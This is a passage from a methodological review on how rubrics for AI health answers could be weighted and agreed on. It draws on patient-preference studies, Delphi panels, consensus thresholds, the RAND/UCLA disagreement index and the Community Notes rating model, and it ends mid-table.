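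Both studies found large differences within each group. In the Canadian interviews, individual physicians and patients accepted anything from one extra bleed to 22. In the follow-up, patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100 and physicians' from 0 to 50. A panel of three patients or three physicians could therefore set almost any points. Patients' answers also varied by country. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* cites an earlier study in which patients in the United States would accept a 6.3-point rise in the risk of less serious bleeding for a one-point fall in the risk of a disabling stroke, while patients in Japan would accept only a 2.2-point rise.

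No single set of points can represent people who differ this much when facing the same choice. Alonso-Coello and colleagues conclude that physicians should tailor treatment to each patient's preferences. A rubric can likewise reward a reply that explains both risks and asks the user which matters more, instead of rewarding the same recommendation for everyone.

Some points will still have to represent an average, and for these it is fairly practical to separate facts from values. Patients can say how many bleeds they consider as bad as one stroke, and clinicians can estimate how many of each a piece of advice prevents, though trial data are a better source. If A's explanation prevented only half a stroke per 1,000 readers, it would be worth between 4 and 5 points even to the Canadian patients, and reply B would score higher under both sets of points.

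### Rubrics written with patients

Few rubrics for health answers give patients this role. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* found that developers often defined the scoring themselves, without reporting how, and didn't draw on users' experience of living with a condition. Physicians wrote the criteria for the one benchmark where each task had its own. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents that deal directly with patients, and clinicians reviewed its 102 criteria.

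PanCanBench came out of work with the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a patient organisation whose staff are among the paper's authors, but patients and carers had no part in the scoring that the paper describes. They supplied the 282 questions by contacting the organisation's help line. Two oncology fellows, physicians training as cancer specialists, independently wrote criteria and points for each question. Language models then tidied the wording and merged duplicates, and a third fellow chose which criteria to keep and settled the points. Kremer and colleagues also got their questions from patient organisations.

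Real questions are clearly better than invented ones, but they don't show what patients consider a good answer. The largest group of questions in PanCanBench, 28%, concerns supportive and palliative care. One person asks how a family should decide whether a relative stops treatment to focus on quality of life. An oncologist can explain what stopping would mean medically, but much of what makes an answer good depends on the family's values.

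The sample rubrics that Zhao and colleagues print are almost entirely clinical. For a question about high-dose vitamin C, an answer earns 10 points for saying that US cancer guidelines don't recommend it, 10 for advising the patient to consult their oncologist, and 1 for mentioning possible toxic effects. Someone deciding whether to have the infusions might want the toxic effects to count for more. Another user writes that doctors confirmed a loved one's cancer yesterday, and asks how to find out whether it has spread to the liver. All eight criteria concern biopsies, scans, blood tests and talking to the oncologist, and none gives points for acknowledging what has just happened to the family.

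Who writes the rubric can also affect which models score best. Anthropic's Claude models scored lowest among the commercial systems, mainly because their answers were too short to cover everything the fellows had listed. The caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study disliked long answers, so a rubric written by caregivers might have rewarded some of that brevity, depending on what the short answers left out.

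Other projects have asked lay people about standards more directly. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a project on health chatbots in Indian languages, showed interviewees hypothetical user questions and asked what they would consider green flags and red flags in the replies. This is a practical way to collect criteria from people who have never seen a rubric. K-Bench went further by including people with experience as patients on its panel.

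Letting patients set the points would be easier than having them write a rubric from scratch. PanCanBench's automated grader grades answers on each criterion separately, so a panel of patients and carers could assign new points to the existing 3,130 criteria. Zhao and colleagues could then rescore all 22 models without grading any answer again. Only criteria the fellows never wrote, such as one for acknowledging the shock of a diagnosis, would require new grading.

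## Delphi rounds and structured discussion

The rules described so far treat each rater's judgment as fixed. Raters can also learn what the others think and then rate again, which may remove some of the disagreement before their judgments are combined. The best evidence on this comes from panels of patients and professionals who choose a core outcome set, a short list of outcomes that every clinical trial in a field should report. This task resembles choosing the criteria of a rubric, because both groups know something relevant and there is no answer key.

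### The steps of a Delphi study

A Delphi study is a series of anonymous questionnaires in which participants see a summary of the others' ratings before they rate again. Webbe, Duffy and colleagues (2019) used one in *Core outcomes in neonatology* to choose outcomes for research on newborn babies in hospital.

1. **Item list.** The researchers collected outcomes from 76 large trials and 62 publications about the views of patients, parents and staff. After merging overlaps they had 104.
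2. **First rating.** Former patients and parents, nurses and therapists, doctors, and researchers each rated every outcome from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant limited importance, and 7 to 9 meant critical. Participants also suggested 10 more outcomes.
3. **Feedback.** Everyone received a bar chart for each outcome that showed how the whole panel had scored it.
4. **Re-rating.** Participants scored the outcomes again, free to keep or change their ratings.
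5. **Stopping.** The survey ended after three rounds, as planned.
6. **Final meeting.** Sixteen people discussed 38 outcomes and voted anonymously on each. Twelve made the final list, including survival, sepsis and quality of life.

Some organisers stop when the ratings settle. In *Developing a core outcome set for periodontal trials*, the organisers stopped after two rounds because average scores had barely moved, and they doubted that the feedback had any influence. After the second round, 82% of the patients but only 3% of the dental professionals and researchers rated abrasion, the wearing away of teeth, as critical. The final meeting left abrasion out of the core outcome set.

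The item list can bias everything that follows. In *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, Sinha, Smyth and Williamson (2011) recommend starting with an open question so that researchers don't impose their own list. A list of outcomes taken from past trials would mostly reflect what earlier researchers cared about.

### Anonymity and its alternatives

In a meeting, people may agree with a senior or talkative colleague to be seen agreeing. Anonymity removes that pressure. A facilitator also controls what participants learn about each other, so nobody can dominate by speaking more. These safeguards matter a great deal when a patient disagrees with a surgeon.

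Anonymity has drawbacks, though. Nobody has to defend a careless rating, and participants can't ask each other what they meant. Anonymity also doesn't necessarily hide which group a rating came from, so a patient who sees a graph labelled "health professionals" can still defer to the professionals' ratings.

The nominal group technique is a compromise between a Delphi and an ordinary meeting. Members meet, but begin by writing down their ideas in silence. They then present their ideas in turn, discuss each one to clarify it, and privately vote on or rank them.

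| | Delphi | Nominal group | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members meet? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they question each other? | No, though some studies pass on written reasons | Yes, at a set stage | Yes, at any time |
| Is the final judgment private? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Practical size | Dozens to hundreds | About 5 to 12 | Small |

Many projects combine these methods. The neonatal panel's final meeting, with its discussion followed by a private vote, worked much like a nominal group.

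### Feedback from one group or from both

An organiser with a mixed panel has to decide whose ratings to show. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that a single summary for the whole panel hides differences between groups and depends on how many people are in each group. Weighting the groups would help, but the handbook identifies no guidance on what the weights should be.

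Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) compared two kinds of feedback in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*. Patients and professionals rated outcomes for bowel cancer surgery and breast reconstruction, and topics to discuss with patients before oesophageal cancer surgery. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see ratings from their own group only, or from both groups, shown separately. They counted the two groups as agreeing on an item if both kept it or both dropped it.

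| Study | Patients and professionals in round 2 | Agreement after own-group feedback | Agreement after feedback from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 164 | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 259 | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 252 | 65% | 78% |

Most of the gain came from the groups agreeing on which items to drop. In the bowel cancer study, the number of items both groups kept was 10 of 46 under either kind of feedback, while the number both dropped rose from 20 to 24. In the breast study, the number both kept rose from 16 to 17, and the number both dropped rose from 12 to 15.

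The oesophageal figures are less comparable because they cover 29 items for one kind of feedback and 51 for the other. But on the 29 items that everyone rated, patients' and professionals' average scores differed by 0.23 points after feedback from both groups and by 0.40 points after feedback from their own group only. Feedback from both groups therefore seems to bring the two groups' scores slightly closer on a nine-point scale.

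The kind of feedback participants saw also changed which items they kept. Depending on the study and the group, between 3% and 22% of items were kept by participants with one kind of feedback but dropped by those with the other. In the first round, bowel cancer patients rated "passing blood" 7 on average, and professionals rated it 5. In the second round, 79% of patients who saw only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings.

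That looks like patients deferring to professionals, but another item moved in the opposite direction. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' ratings were less likely to call it essential than patients in the other arm (56% against 74%). The arms had only 42 and 44 patients, so gaps of this size on a few of 46 items could be partly due to chance.

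Patients' ratings also influenced professionals. Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, reported that professionals in the oesophageal trial who saw patients' ratings rated 21 items as important, compared with 16 among those who didn't. However, the counts that Brookes and colleagues later published imply that professionals had already kept all 21 in the first round, so seeing patients' ratings didn't lead them to add any of the 15 items that only patients had kept.

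Brookes and colleagues recommend showing every participant each group's ratings separately. *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care* used this approach, showing participants their own earlier score, each group's median, and separate graphs for parents and professionals.

### What happened to the parents' ratings

In the neonatal study, everyone saw one combined graph. The groups had started with different priorities. Across the outcomes, parents' and former patients' average first-round scores correlated at 0.83 with those of nurses and therapists, but at only 0.51 with those of doctors. Doctors' and researchers' scores correlated at 0.96.

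| Group | Started round 1 | Finished round 1 | Finished round 2 | Finished round 3 | Finished round 3, as share of starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and former patients | 244 | 111 | 61 | 53 | 22% |
| Nurses and therapists | 53 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 62% |
| Doctors | 83 | 74 | 62 | 59 | 71% |
| Researchers | 34 | 31 | 26 | 28 | 82% |

Parents and former patients made up 59% of the participants who started the Delphi process and 31% of those who finished. Their share of the combined graph also fell, from 43% after the first round to 33% after the second. Webbe and colleagues reduced the effect of this dropout by requiring agreement within each group, so parents didn't lose influence over the agreement test merely because there were fewer of them.

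Of the 191 parents and former patients who dropped out, 133 never finished the first questionnaire. These 133 hadn't seen any feedback, so they can't have left because it showed them to be in a minority. The researchers suggest caring commitments as a reason, and each questionnaire took about 20 minutes.

The remaining parents still had some priorities that differed from the doctors'. Their ten highest-rated outcomes in the last round included pain, suffering, bonding with the baby and parental involvement. None of these was in the doctors' top ten or made the final list.

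### How participants experience the process

In *Participating in core outcome set development via Delphi surveys*, Biggane, Williamson and colleagues (2019) interviewed 13 patients and 11 health professionals from seven studies. Many liked taking part, and some patients were pleased that researchers had asked them at all. People with earlier experience usually understood the purpose, but several first-time patients didn't, and one worried that they "didn't really contribute anything to the research".

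Participants were also unsure whose views to give. One patient tried to score only her own priorities, while another drew on what she had heard through a patient organisation. One woman imagined herself in men's place to answer questions about outcomes that only men experience. Biggane and colleagues advise organisers to ask for people's own views in the first round, and to say clearly in later rounds that nobody has to change a score.

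The nine-point scale also caused trouble. Some people liked it, but one professional asked how a 6 differed from a 7. In many studies, that difference decides whether a rating counts as "critical".

Feedback affected people in different ways. One professional felt "moments of almost insecurity" on seeing how other experts had answered. A patient changed some answers after thinking harder about what it would be like to have a particular procedure. Insecurity could lead people to defer to others, while the patient's rethinking is closer to learning. Most interviewees had professional occupations, so people who find questionnaires difficult may have had a worse experience than these accounts suggest.

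### Learning, deference or dropout

Dropout can produce apparent agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of 50 parents (60%) rate an outcome as critical. If 10 of the other 20 leave, the figure rises to 75%. Sinha and colleagues warn that people with minority views may be especially likely to leave.

Comparing the first-round ratings of people who left with those of people who stayed can show whether dropout may have affected the results. Webbe and colleagues found significant differences on 19 outcomes. For two of these outcomes, the difference was large enough to affect whether the outcome qualified, and they sent both to the final meeting. But their comparison pooled all the groups, and most of the people who left were parents or former patients, so some of the differences may be between parents and doctors. A comparison within each group would be more informative. Dropout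 is less likely to explain the results of Brookes and colleagues' trials, where it was similar under both kinds of feedback.

Learning and deference are harder to tell apart because the patients in those trials saw numbers without reasons. A patient who lowered the score for passing blood may have sensibly inferred that surgeons knew something, or may just have felt outranked. Participants also changed about half of their ratings whichever feedback they saw, and since the trials had no arm without feedback, some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

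Showing some people reasons without ratings helps separate the effects of the two. Brookes and colleagues describe an experiment by Meijering and Tobi in which some participants received only reasons and others received both reasons and ratings. The amount of change was similar in both groups, but participants who saw only reasons agreed less with one another. Seeing ratings as well as reasons therefore seems to bring people closer to agreement than seeing reasons alone.

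Organisers can also ask people why they changed their scores. The protocol for *Development of a Core Outcome Set for Family and Community Nursing* requires a justification when, for example, a score moves from "not critical" to "critical". People may invent reasons afterwards, but an answer such as "the doctors know best" would still suggest that they deferred to the experts.

Inter-rater reliability can only be measured before raters receive feedback. In *DeliChess* (2026), trainee annotators matched reference labels 65% of the time at first and 92% after seeing the labels and revising their answers. The paper warns that the 92% figure measures how trainees respond to a reference, not how well independent raters agree.

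### Which disagreements discussion resolves

When a task has correct answers, researchers can check whether people moved towards them. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. They formed groups of three, each with one dissenter. The groups discussed each case in writing, and then each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

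Two smaller groups of workers reconsidered their answers without discussion. A group of 26 saw how others had voted, and a group of 24 saw no new information. On the sentences about people and places, only discussion improved accuracy, which suggests that the benefit came from exchanging reasons rather than seeing votes. However, the comparison groups were small, and the scoring left out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases. In *Cicero* (2018), crowdworkers were also more accurate when they could reply to each other over several turns than when they exchanged arguments only once.

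Groups reached agreement less often when members blamed their disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Members gave these explanations after the discussion, so failure to agree may have influenced what they blamed. When groups did agree, they were right more often if members blamed missing context, and less often if they said the case needed more expertise. Lay raters who all believe the antacid claim are unlikely to correct it by talking to each other.

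Discussions in which one person wrote much more than the others reached agreement more often, and reached the correct answer more often. The person who writes the most can evidently be the one who has noticed something the others missed. In a mixed health panel, that person may well be a clinician. This would help the panel judge the antacid claim, but it could keep patients from saying how much inconvenience a precaution is worth.

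Groups settled on the majority's answer in about half of cases, and Schaekermann and colleagues conclude from this that their method discouraged people from simply following the majority. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the result doesn't show that minorities often persuaded anyone.

### Adjudication in eye images

Experts can gain from discussion too. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. They first worked alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus, a process called adjudication.

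Individually, the three specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote would have caught 88.1%, so discussion was needed to catch the other 11.9%. The consensus came from these same specialists, and no independent test confirmed it. Still, many disagreements were about things one person could point out to another, such as a speck of dust on the lens that looked like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

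Discussion also showed that the specialists had been applying different rules. When looking for signs of swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits up to twice as far away as the protocol specified. A majority vote would have combined their judgments as if they had all used the same rule.

The antacid sentence is like the speck of dust, because one clinician can point it out and the others can check. When people disagree about standards, they have nothing similar to point to.

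### Discussion among people who rate AI output

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians scored the severity of stigma in passages written by language models. When their scores differed by more than one point, the research team resolved simple misunderstandings and left the clinical questions for the clinicians to discuss. The clinicians agreed on a new score in most of these cases, and the team averaged their scores in the rest. The team also updated the rubric when a discussion revealed a situation it didn't cover.

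In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), five of the researchers rated how demanding 900 test items were, with three raters per item. They then met to discuss ratings that differed by two points or more. They call this a Delphi meeting, although Delphi participants are usually anonymous to one another and these raters were not. They traced disagreements to misread words, gaps in knowledge and cultural differences. In a few cases, raters couldn't explain their own scores. Discussion helps catch such mistakes, which would count as opinions in a vote.

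Health evaluations often leave discussion until a late stage. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five specialists judged 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease, and a majority vote decided which were potentially unsafe. Two kidney specialists then discussed how to describe those answers. An answer that only two of the five considered unsafe would not have been discussed, although Krause and colleagues found additional disease in cases of this sort.

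Discussing only the items a vote can't settle takes less work than discussing every item. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, three crowdworkers labelled each of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher decided the 152 to which all three gave different labels. This works if the main worry is items with no majority label, but not if the majority may be wrong.

### Language models in the discussion

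A language model can help people prepare for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 people into 391 groups of three to discuss US policies such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video.

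Discussions scored about a third of a standard deviation higher for quality after the chatbot session than after the video, and the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Participants changed their opinions by similar amounts overall in all three conditions, but those who used the chatbot made more of the change before the discussion. The same language model was both the chatbot and the judge of quality, so its scores may have been biased towards the style it had encouraged, although the researchers checked them against another model and a sample of human ratings. Improving the arguments in a discussion also doesn't guarantee that the group will reach a better verdict.

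*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately people judged claims about little-known scientific developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. By design, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Individual accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among the methods with several judges, which included deliberation, a weighted vote was the most accurate, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Reading both sides and then voting may therefore work better than asking the judges to reach a verdict together, at least on questions of fact.

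Replacing the people with models is riskier. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) simulated discussions between two experts who had first disagreed on 336 utterances. Even when given the experts' original labels, the simulation reached their eventual consensus only about half the time. In a test without those labels, simulated annotators disagreed on 110 utterances and resolved 100 of them, but only 21.8% of the 110 ended with the right label. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), however, AI reviewers moved closer to human reviewers' verdicts on papers after discussing them.

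A model can increase agreement among raters even if it only makes suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who labelled videos with the same AI suggestions agreed more with each other than people who had no suggestions (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were hardly any closer to a reference based on six people's labels (0.64 against 0.63). AI moderation could also make recruitment harder. Survey respondents in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected it to be worse.

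### Setting a rubric by Delphi

A Delphi study could settle which criteria belong in a rubric and how much each should count. Gu and Wang (2026) tried this in *Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots*. Twenty professionals rated 26 possible criteria in two rounds, with an online meeting in between, and ended with 17. They then compared the criteria in pairs, stating how much more important one was than the other, and these comparisons were used to calculate weights that add up to 1.

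The result depends heavily on the panel and the item list. Gu and Wang describe the index as taking a patient perspective, but ten of the experts came from hospital quality departments, seven from universities and three from health commissions, and none took part as a patient. The index weights a chatbot's "kind name, image, and voice" at 0.060 and a clear statement of the limits of its answers at 0.050. None of the 17 definitions requires the medical advice to be correct.

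Some of the odd weighting comes from how the criteria are grouped. The panel gave reliability more weight than human-likeness (0.237 against 0.187), but reliability has four criteria and human-likeness has three. If each group's weight were split equally among its criteria, each reliability criterion would get 0.059, less than the 0.062 for each human-likeness criterion. A panel should therefore see the final points and a few scored answers before it approves the points.

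A Delphi for the chest-tightness rubric could begin by asking patients and clinicians what a good answer would contain, then show them each group's ratings separately, with reasons. Ratings from 1 to 9 would help choose the criteria but wouldn't determine how many points each is worth, because a criterion rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as important as one rated 4. To set the points, the panel would need to compare criteria directly, as in the studies that asked how many bleeds were as bad as one stroke. A language model could draft the list of criteria. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* describes using one to draft items from conflicting clinical guidelines, while people vote and, where relevant, patient advocates check that the items are clear.

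The list of items in a Delphi round has to be short. If 104 outcomes take 20 minutes, the 3,130 criteria in the pancreatic cancer benchmark would take about ten hours per round. Rating whole answers takes much longer. Bologna and colleagues' physicians needed 239 seconds per answer, so one rater would need about 330 hours to rate 5,000 answers once, and would have to start again for the next model. Gu and Wang's process ran from February to June 2025 for 26 criteria. Even without repeated rounds, the three physicians in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* assessed 800 answers over June and July 2024.

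Discussing only contested answers doesn't solve the problem either. HealthBench's physicians split on about 6,600 cases. Discussing each case for five minutes would take two physicians roughly 550 hours.

It is more practical to discuss a small sample and turn the outcome into a rule. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people discussed only cases where disagreement was the main source of uncertainty, then wrote a guideline for similar ones. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find missing rules before five people labelled each item independently. No two of the five chose the same label on only about 1% of items, which the paper treats as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. A better check would measure how often new raters agree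 when they apply the guideline to new answers without discussing them.

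## Consensus thresholds and vetoes

When discussion doesn't resolve a disagreement, a panel needs a rule for deciding whether it has agreed enough to act. Medical guideline panels have long used such rules. Most of the rules require support well above half, and some also limit how many members may object. The chest-tightness answer would fail under nearly all of them, although 13 of the 20 raters accepted it.

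### Limits on support and objection

GRADE is a widely used system for rating medical evidence and turning it into recommendations. *A protocol of Chinese expert consensuses for the management of health risk* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a voting rule that follows it. Each panel member takes one of five positions on a measure, from "definitely do it" to "definitely don't do it", with a neutral option in the middle. The panel recommends the measure if at least 50% favour it and fewer than 20% prefer the alternative; otherwise it makes no recommendation. A recommendation is strong if at least 70% of the panel endorse it as strong, and weak if not.

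The chest-tightness answer gets no recommendation, with 65% in favour and 35% against. Weighting the two groups equally changes the split to 59% and 41% but not the result. The answer fails only because of the limit on objections. On a panel of 20, at least four objectors (20%) are needed to block an answer, so the four clinicians could block any answer by voting against it together. They would lose that power if one more lay rater joined, because four of 21 is 19%.

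Adding a neutral option, such as an "unsure" button, to the rating form also makes it easier for answers to pass. The 20 raters could only accept or reject. If four of the seven who rejected the answer had been unsure and could have said so, the vote would have been 13 for and 3 against, enough for a weak recommendation.

A developer has to either release an answer or withhold it, so a consensus rule also needs a default for inconclusive votes. A medical guideline panel doesn't need one, because it can leave a question open and doctors will go on using their own judgment.

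Delphi studies usually ask for ratings from 1 to 9. According to *How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023), the best-described consensus rule requires 70% of participants to score an item 7 to 9, and no more than about 15% to score it 1 to 3. Some studies apply this rule to the whole panel and others to each group separately. Suppose the raters who accepted the chest-tightness answer scored it 7 to 9 and the others scored it 1 to 3.

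| | Scored 7–9 (over 70% needed) | Scored 1–3 (under 15% needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 25% | 75% |
| Patients | 83% | 17% |
| Community raters | 70% | 30% |
| All 20 raters | 65% | 35% |

The answer fails for the panel as a whole and within every group. The clinicians' 25% is the biggest obstacle to passing in every group, but the answer would still fail if no clinician had objected, because the one patient who objected is 17% of the patients. In any group of six or fewer, a single low score exceeds the 15% limit, so this rule gives each clinician and each patient here a veto. That was hardly a concern in the neonatal Delphi, where even the smallest group had 28 members in the last round. An evaluator with a small panel should state the limit as a number of people.

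### The RAND/UCLA disagreement index

The RAND/UCLA method measures agreement among experts without requiring it. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes how nine experts rate how appropriate a treatment is from 1 to 9, discuss their ratings and rate again. If the panel doesn't disagree, a median of 7 to 9 makes the treatment appropriate and a median of 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. A median of 4 to 6 makes it uncertain. By one test, the panel disagrees if at least one expert rates the treatment 1 to 3 and at least one rates it 7 to 9.

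On a panel of 20, almost any contested question would meet that test. Larger panels can use a disagreement index instead:

$$D = \frac{P_{70} - P_{30}}{2.35 + 1.5\,\left|\,5 - \frac{P_{30}+P_{70}}{2}\right|}$$

$P_{30}$ and $P_{70}$ are the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, so the numerator is the spread of the middle 40%. The denominator is the threshold for that spread, which is lowest when the ratings centre on 5. An index of 1 or more counts as disagreement.

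Pingray, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for optimising early detection and obstetric first response management*, used the method to decide when doctors should start treating heavy bleeding during a caesarean. Twenty experts voted on a threshold of 750 ml of blood loss with continued bleeding, or signs of instability at any volume. Seven rated it 1 to 3, four rated it 4 to 6, and nine rated it 7 to 9, with a median of 6. Percentiles of 3 and 8 fit these figures, and they give

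$$D = \frac{8-3}{2.35 + 1.5 \times 0.5} = 1.6$$

The experts disagreed, so the threshold was classed as "uncertain". A threshold of 500 ml was classed as "appropriate", with 16 ratings of 7 to 9 and one below 4.

Pingray and colleagues report an index of 3.13 for the first vote, and negative values for votes with near agreement, which this formula can't produce. They seem to have left out the absolute value, because without it the denominator above is 1.6 and the index is 3.13. The mistake doesn't change any of their verdicts, but anyone who copies the calculation would need to restore the absolute value.

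Suppose everyone who accepted the chest-tightness answer gave it a 7 and everyone who rejected it gave it a 3. The median is 7, which would make the answer appropriate, but the index is 4/2.35, or 1.7, so the answer is uncertain.

The index has a serious weakness for mixed panels, because the lowest and highest 30% of ratings don't affect it. If all four clinicians gave the answer a 1 and all 16 lay raters gave it an 8, the 30th and 70th percentiles would both be 8, the index would be zero, and the method would classify the answer as appropriate without disagreement. An evaluator who uses this method should calculate the clinicians' median and index separately.

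Pingray and colleagues also use the label "uncertain" both for items that most experts find middling and for items that divide them. An answer that everyone rates 5 probably needs rewriting, but when an answer gets both 2s and 8s, the next step is to find out what the raters disagree about.

### Nine rules applied to the same ratings

To test how much the choice of rule matters, Webbe and colleagues applied nine published rules to the final ratings from the neonatal Delphi study and another on gastroschisis, a birth defect in which the bowel develops outside the body. The table shows how many outcomes passed under each of six of these rules.

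| Rule | Neonatal study (114 outcomes) | Gastroschisis study (87 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of participants score above 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Over 70% score 7–9 and under 15% score 1–3, in every group | 15 | 18 |
| Over 75% of participants score 7–9 | 21 | 25 |
| Over 70% score 7–9 and under 15% score 1–3, across the whole panel | 24 | 27 |
| Over 60% score 7–9 in three of four groups, including a patient group | 29 | 33 |
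| Median of 7–9 in every group | 44 | 39 |

In the neonatal study, almost nine times as many outcomes passed under the most lenient rule as under the strictest. The choice of summary statistic made little difference by comparison, since rankings by mean, median and share of high scores correlated with one another at more than 0.9.

The second and fourth rules have the same thresholds and differ only in whether each group has to meet them. An outcome that passes in every group must also pass across the whole panel, so in each study, nine outcomes had enough support overall but lacked it in at least one group. Requiring agreement within each group therefore excluded about a third of the outcomes that passed the pooled rule.

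Webbe and colleagues also compared the results with the two projects' final core outcome sets. Their figures imply that the strictest rule selected only five of the 12 neonatal outcomes, while the most lenient selected all 12 but also 32 others. The 70% rule within every group selected 11 of the 12 in the neonatal study but only five of the eight in the gastroschisis study. No rule was best in both studies. The final sets aren't an independent standard, because each came from a meeting whose agenda depended partly on one of these rules.

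Webbe and colleagues conclude that organisers should choose a rule in advance and keep to it. This matters especially for a developer, who could otherwise look at the ratings and then pick a rule that passes the model. An adapted version of the fifth rule, requiring over 60% in two of the three groups including patients, would pass the chest-tightness answer despite the clinicians' objections.

### What one patient seat can change

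German guideline panels give patients a formal vote. *Initial surgical management of injuries to the upper extremities* (Berk, Könsgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for part of the national guideline on severe injuries. Each participating organisation has one vote, including Unfall-Opfer-Bayern, which represents patients. The delegates discuss each recommendation and then vote anonymously online. Those with a relevant conflict of interest don't vote, and the agreement rate excludes abstentions.

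| Agreement | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 95% | Strong consensus | Accepted |
| Over 75%, up to 95% | Consensus | Accepted, with dissenting views explained in the text |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | Majority approval | Returned for revision and more discussion |
| Under 50% | No approval | Rejected |

At 65%, the chest-tightness answer would go back for revision. That seems good, because deleting the sentence about the antacid might win over some clinicians without losing any lay raters' support.

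Suppose 20 organisations vote and only the patients' organisation objects. Agreement is then exactly 95%, so the recommendation drops from strong consensus to consensus and the guideline must include an explanation of the objection. With 21 or more votes, a lone objection has neither effect. Blocking a recommendation takes five objections out of 20 votes, so the patients' vote is decisive only if exactly four other organisations object.

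Patient representatives therefore have more influence through what they say before the vote. In Berk and colleagues' guideline, they also reviewed the draft recommendations and the reasoning behind them. All five recommendations reached strong consensus, so we can learn little from the vote about what happens when patients disagree.

Other panels give patients a similarly small share. The commission for the German oesophageal cancer guideline had one patient representative (Ebert, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025, *German guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of squamous-cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma*). Wang and colleagues plan panels of 20 to 30 people, with three or four seats for economists, patients and the public combined. Blocking a recommendation takes objections from 20% of the panel, so four of these members could block one on their own only if the panel had exactly 20 people.

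A separate vote gives patients more power than a few seats on a large panel would. In *Protocol for a clinical practice guideline on acupuncture* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 17 experts and two patient representatives score the outcomes that the guideline might consider, such as pain or disability. The guideline will consider only outcomes that both groups rate as important, so the patients can veto an outcome but can't add one without the experts' agreement. Only the experts vote on the recommendations. This resembles dividing criteria between groups, with patients helping to decide what to measure and experts judging whether the treatment achieves it. But with only two patients, one person's preference could determine whether an outcome is included.

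Machielsen, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Determining core quality of life outcomes for patients with vulvar cancer*, went further and included any outcome that patients rated highly in the second round, even if fewer than 70% of professionals did. Eleven outcomes qualified on patients' ratings alone, and participants in the final meeting could discuss them but not vote them out. The final list of 45 outcomes is long for a core set, compared with 12 in the neonatal set.

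This rule makes sense for quality of life after surgery but would be dangerous for medical accuracy.

### Community Notes

The social media platform X has an unusual way of requiring support from different sides. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then decides which notes everyone sees. It uses a model that *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced under the programme's earlier name:

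$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The left side is the rating that the model predicts rater $u$ will give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. On the right, $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is how readily this rater calls notes helpful. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The last term, $i_n$, is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

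Matrix factorization estimates all these numbers together from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. It looks for the values whose predictions come closest to the actual ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm infers viewpoints from differences in how people vote. It does this without any labels for who is liberal or conservative.

A simplified example shows why one-sided support doesn't count. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1, and ten have a viewpoint of −1. Two notes each get 90 "helpful" ratings out of 100.

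| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Viewpoint of note ($f_n$) | Score ($i_n$) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
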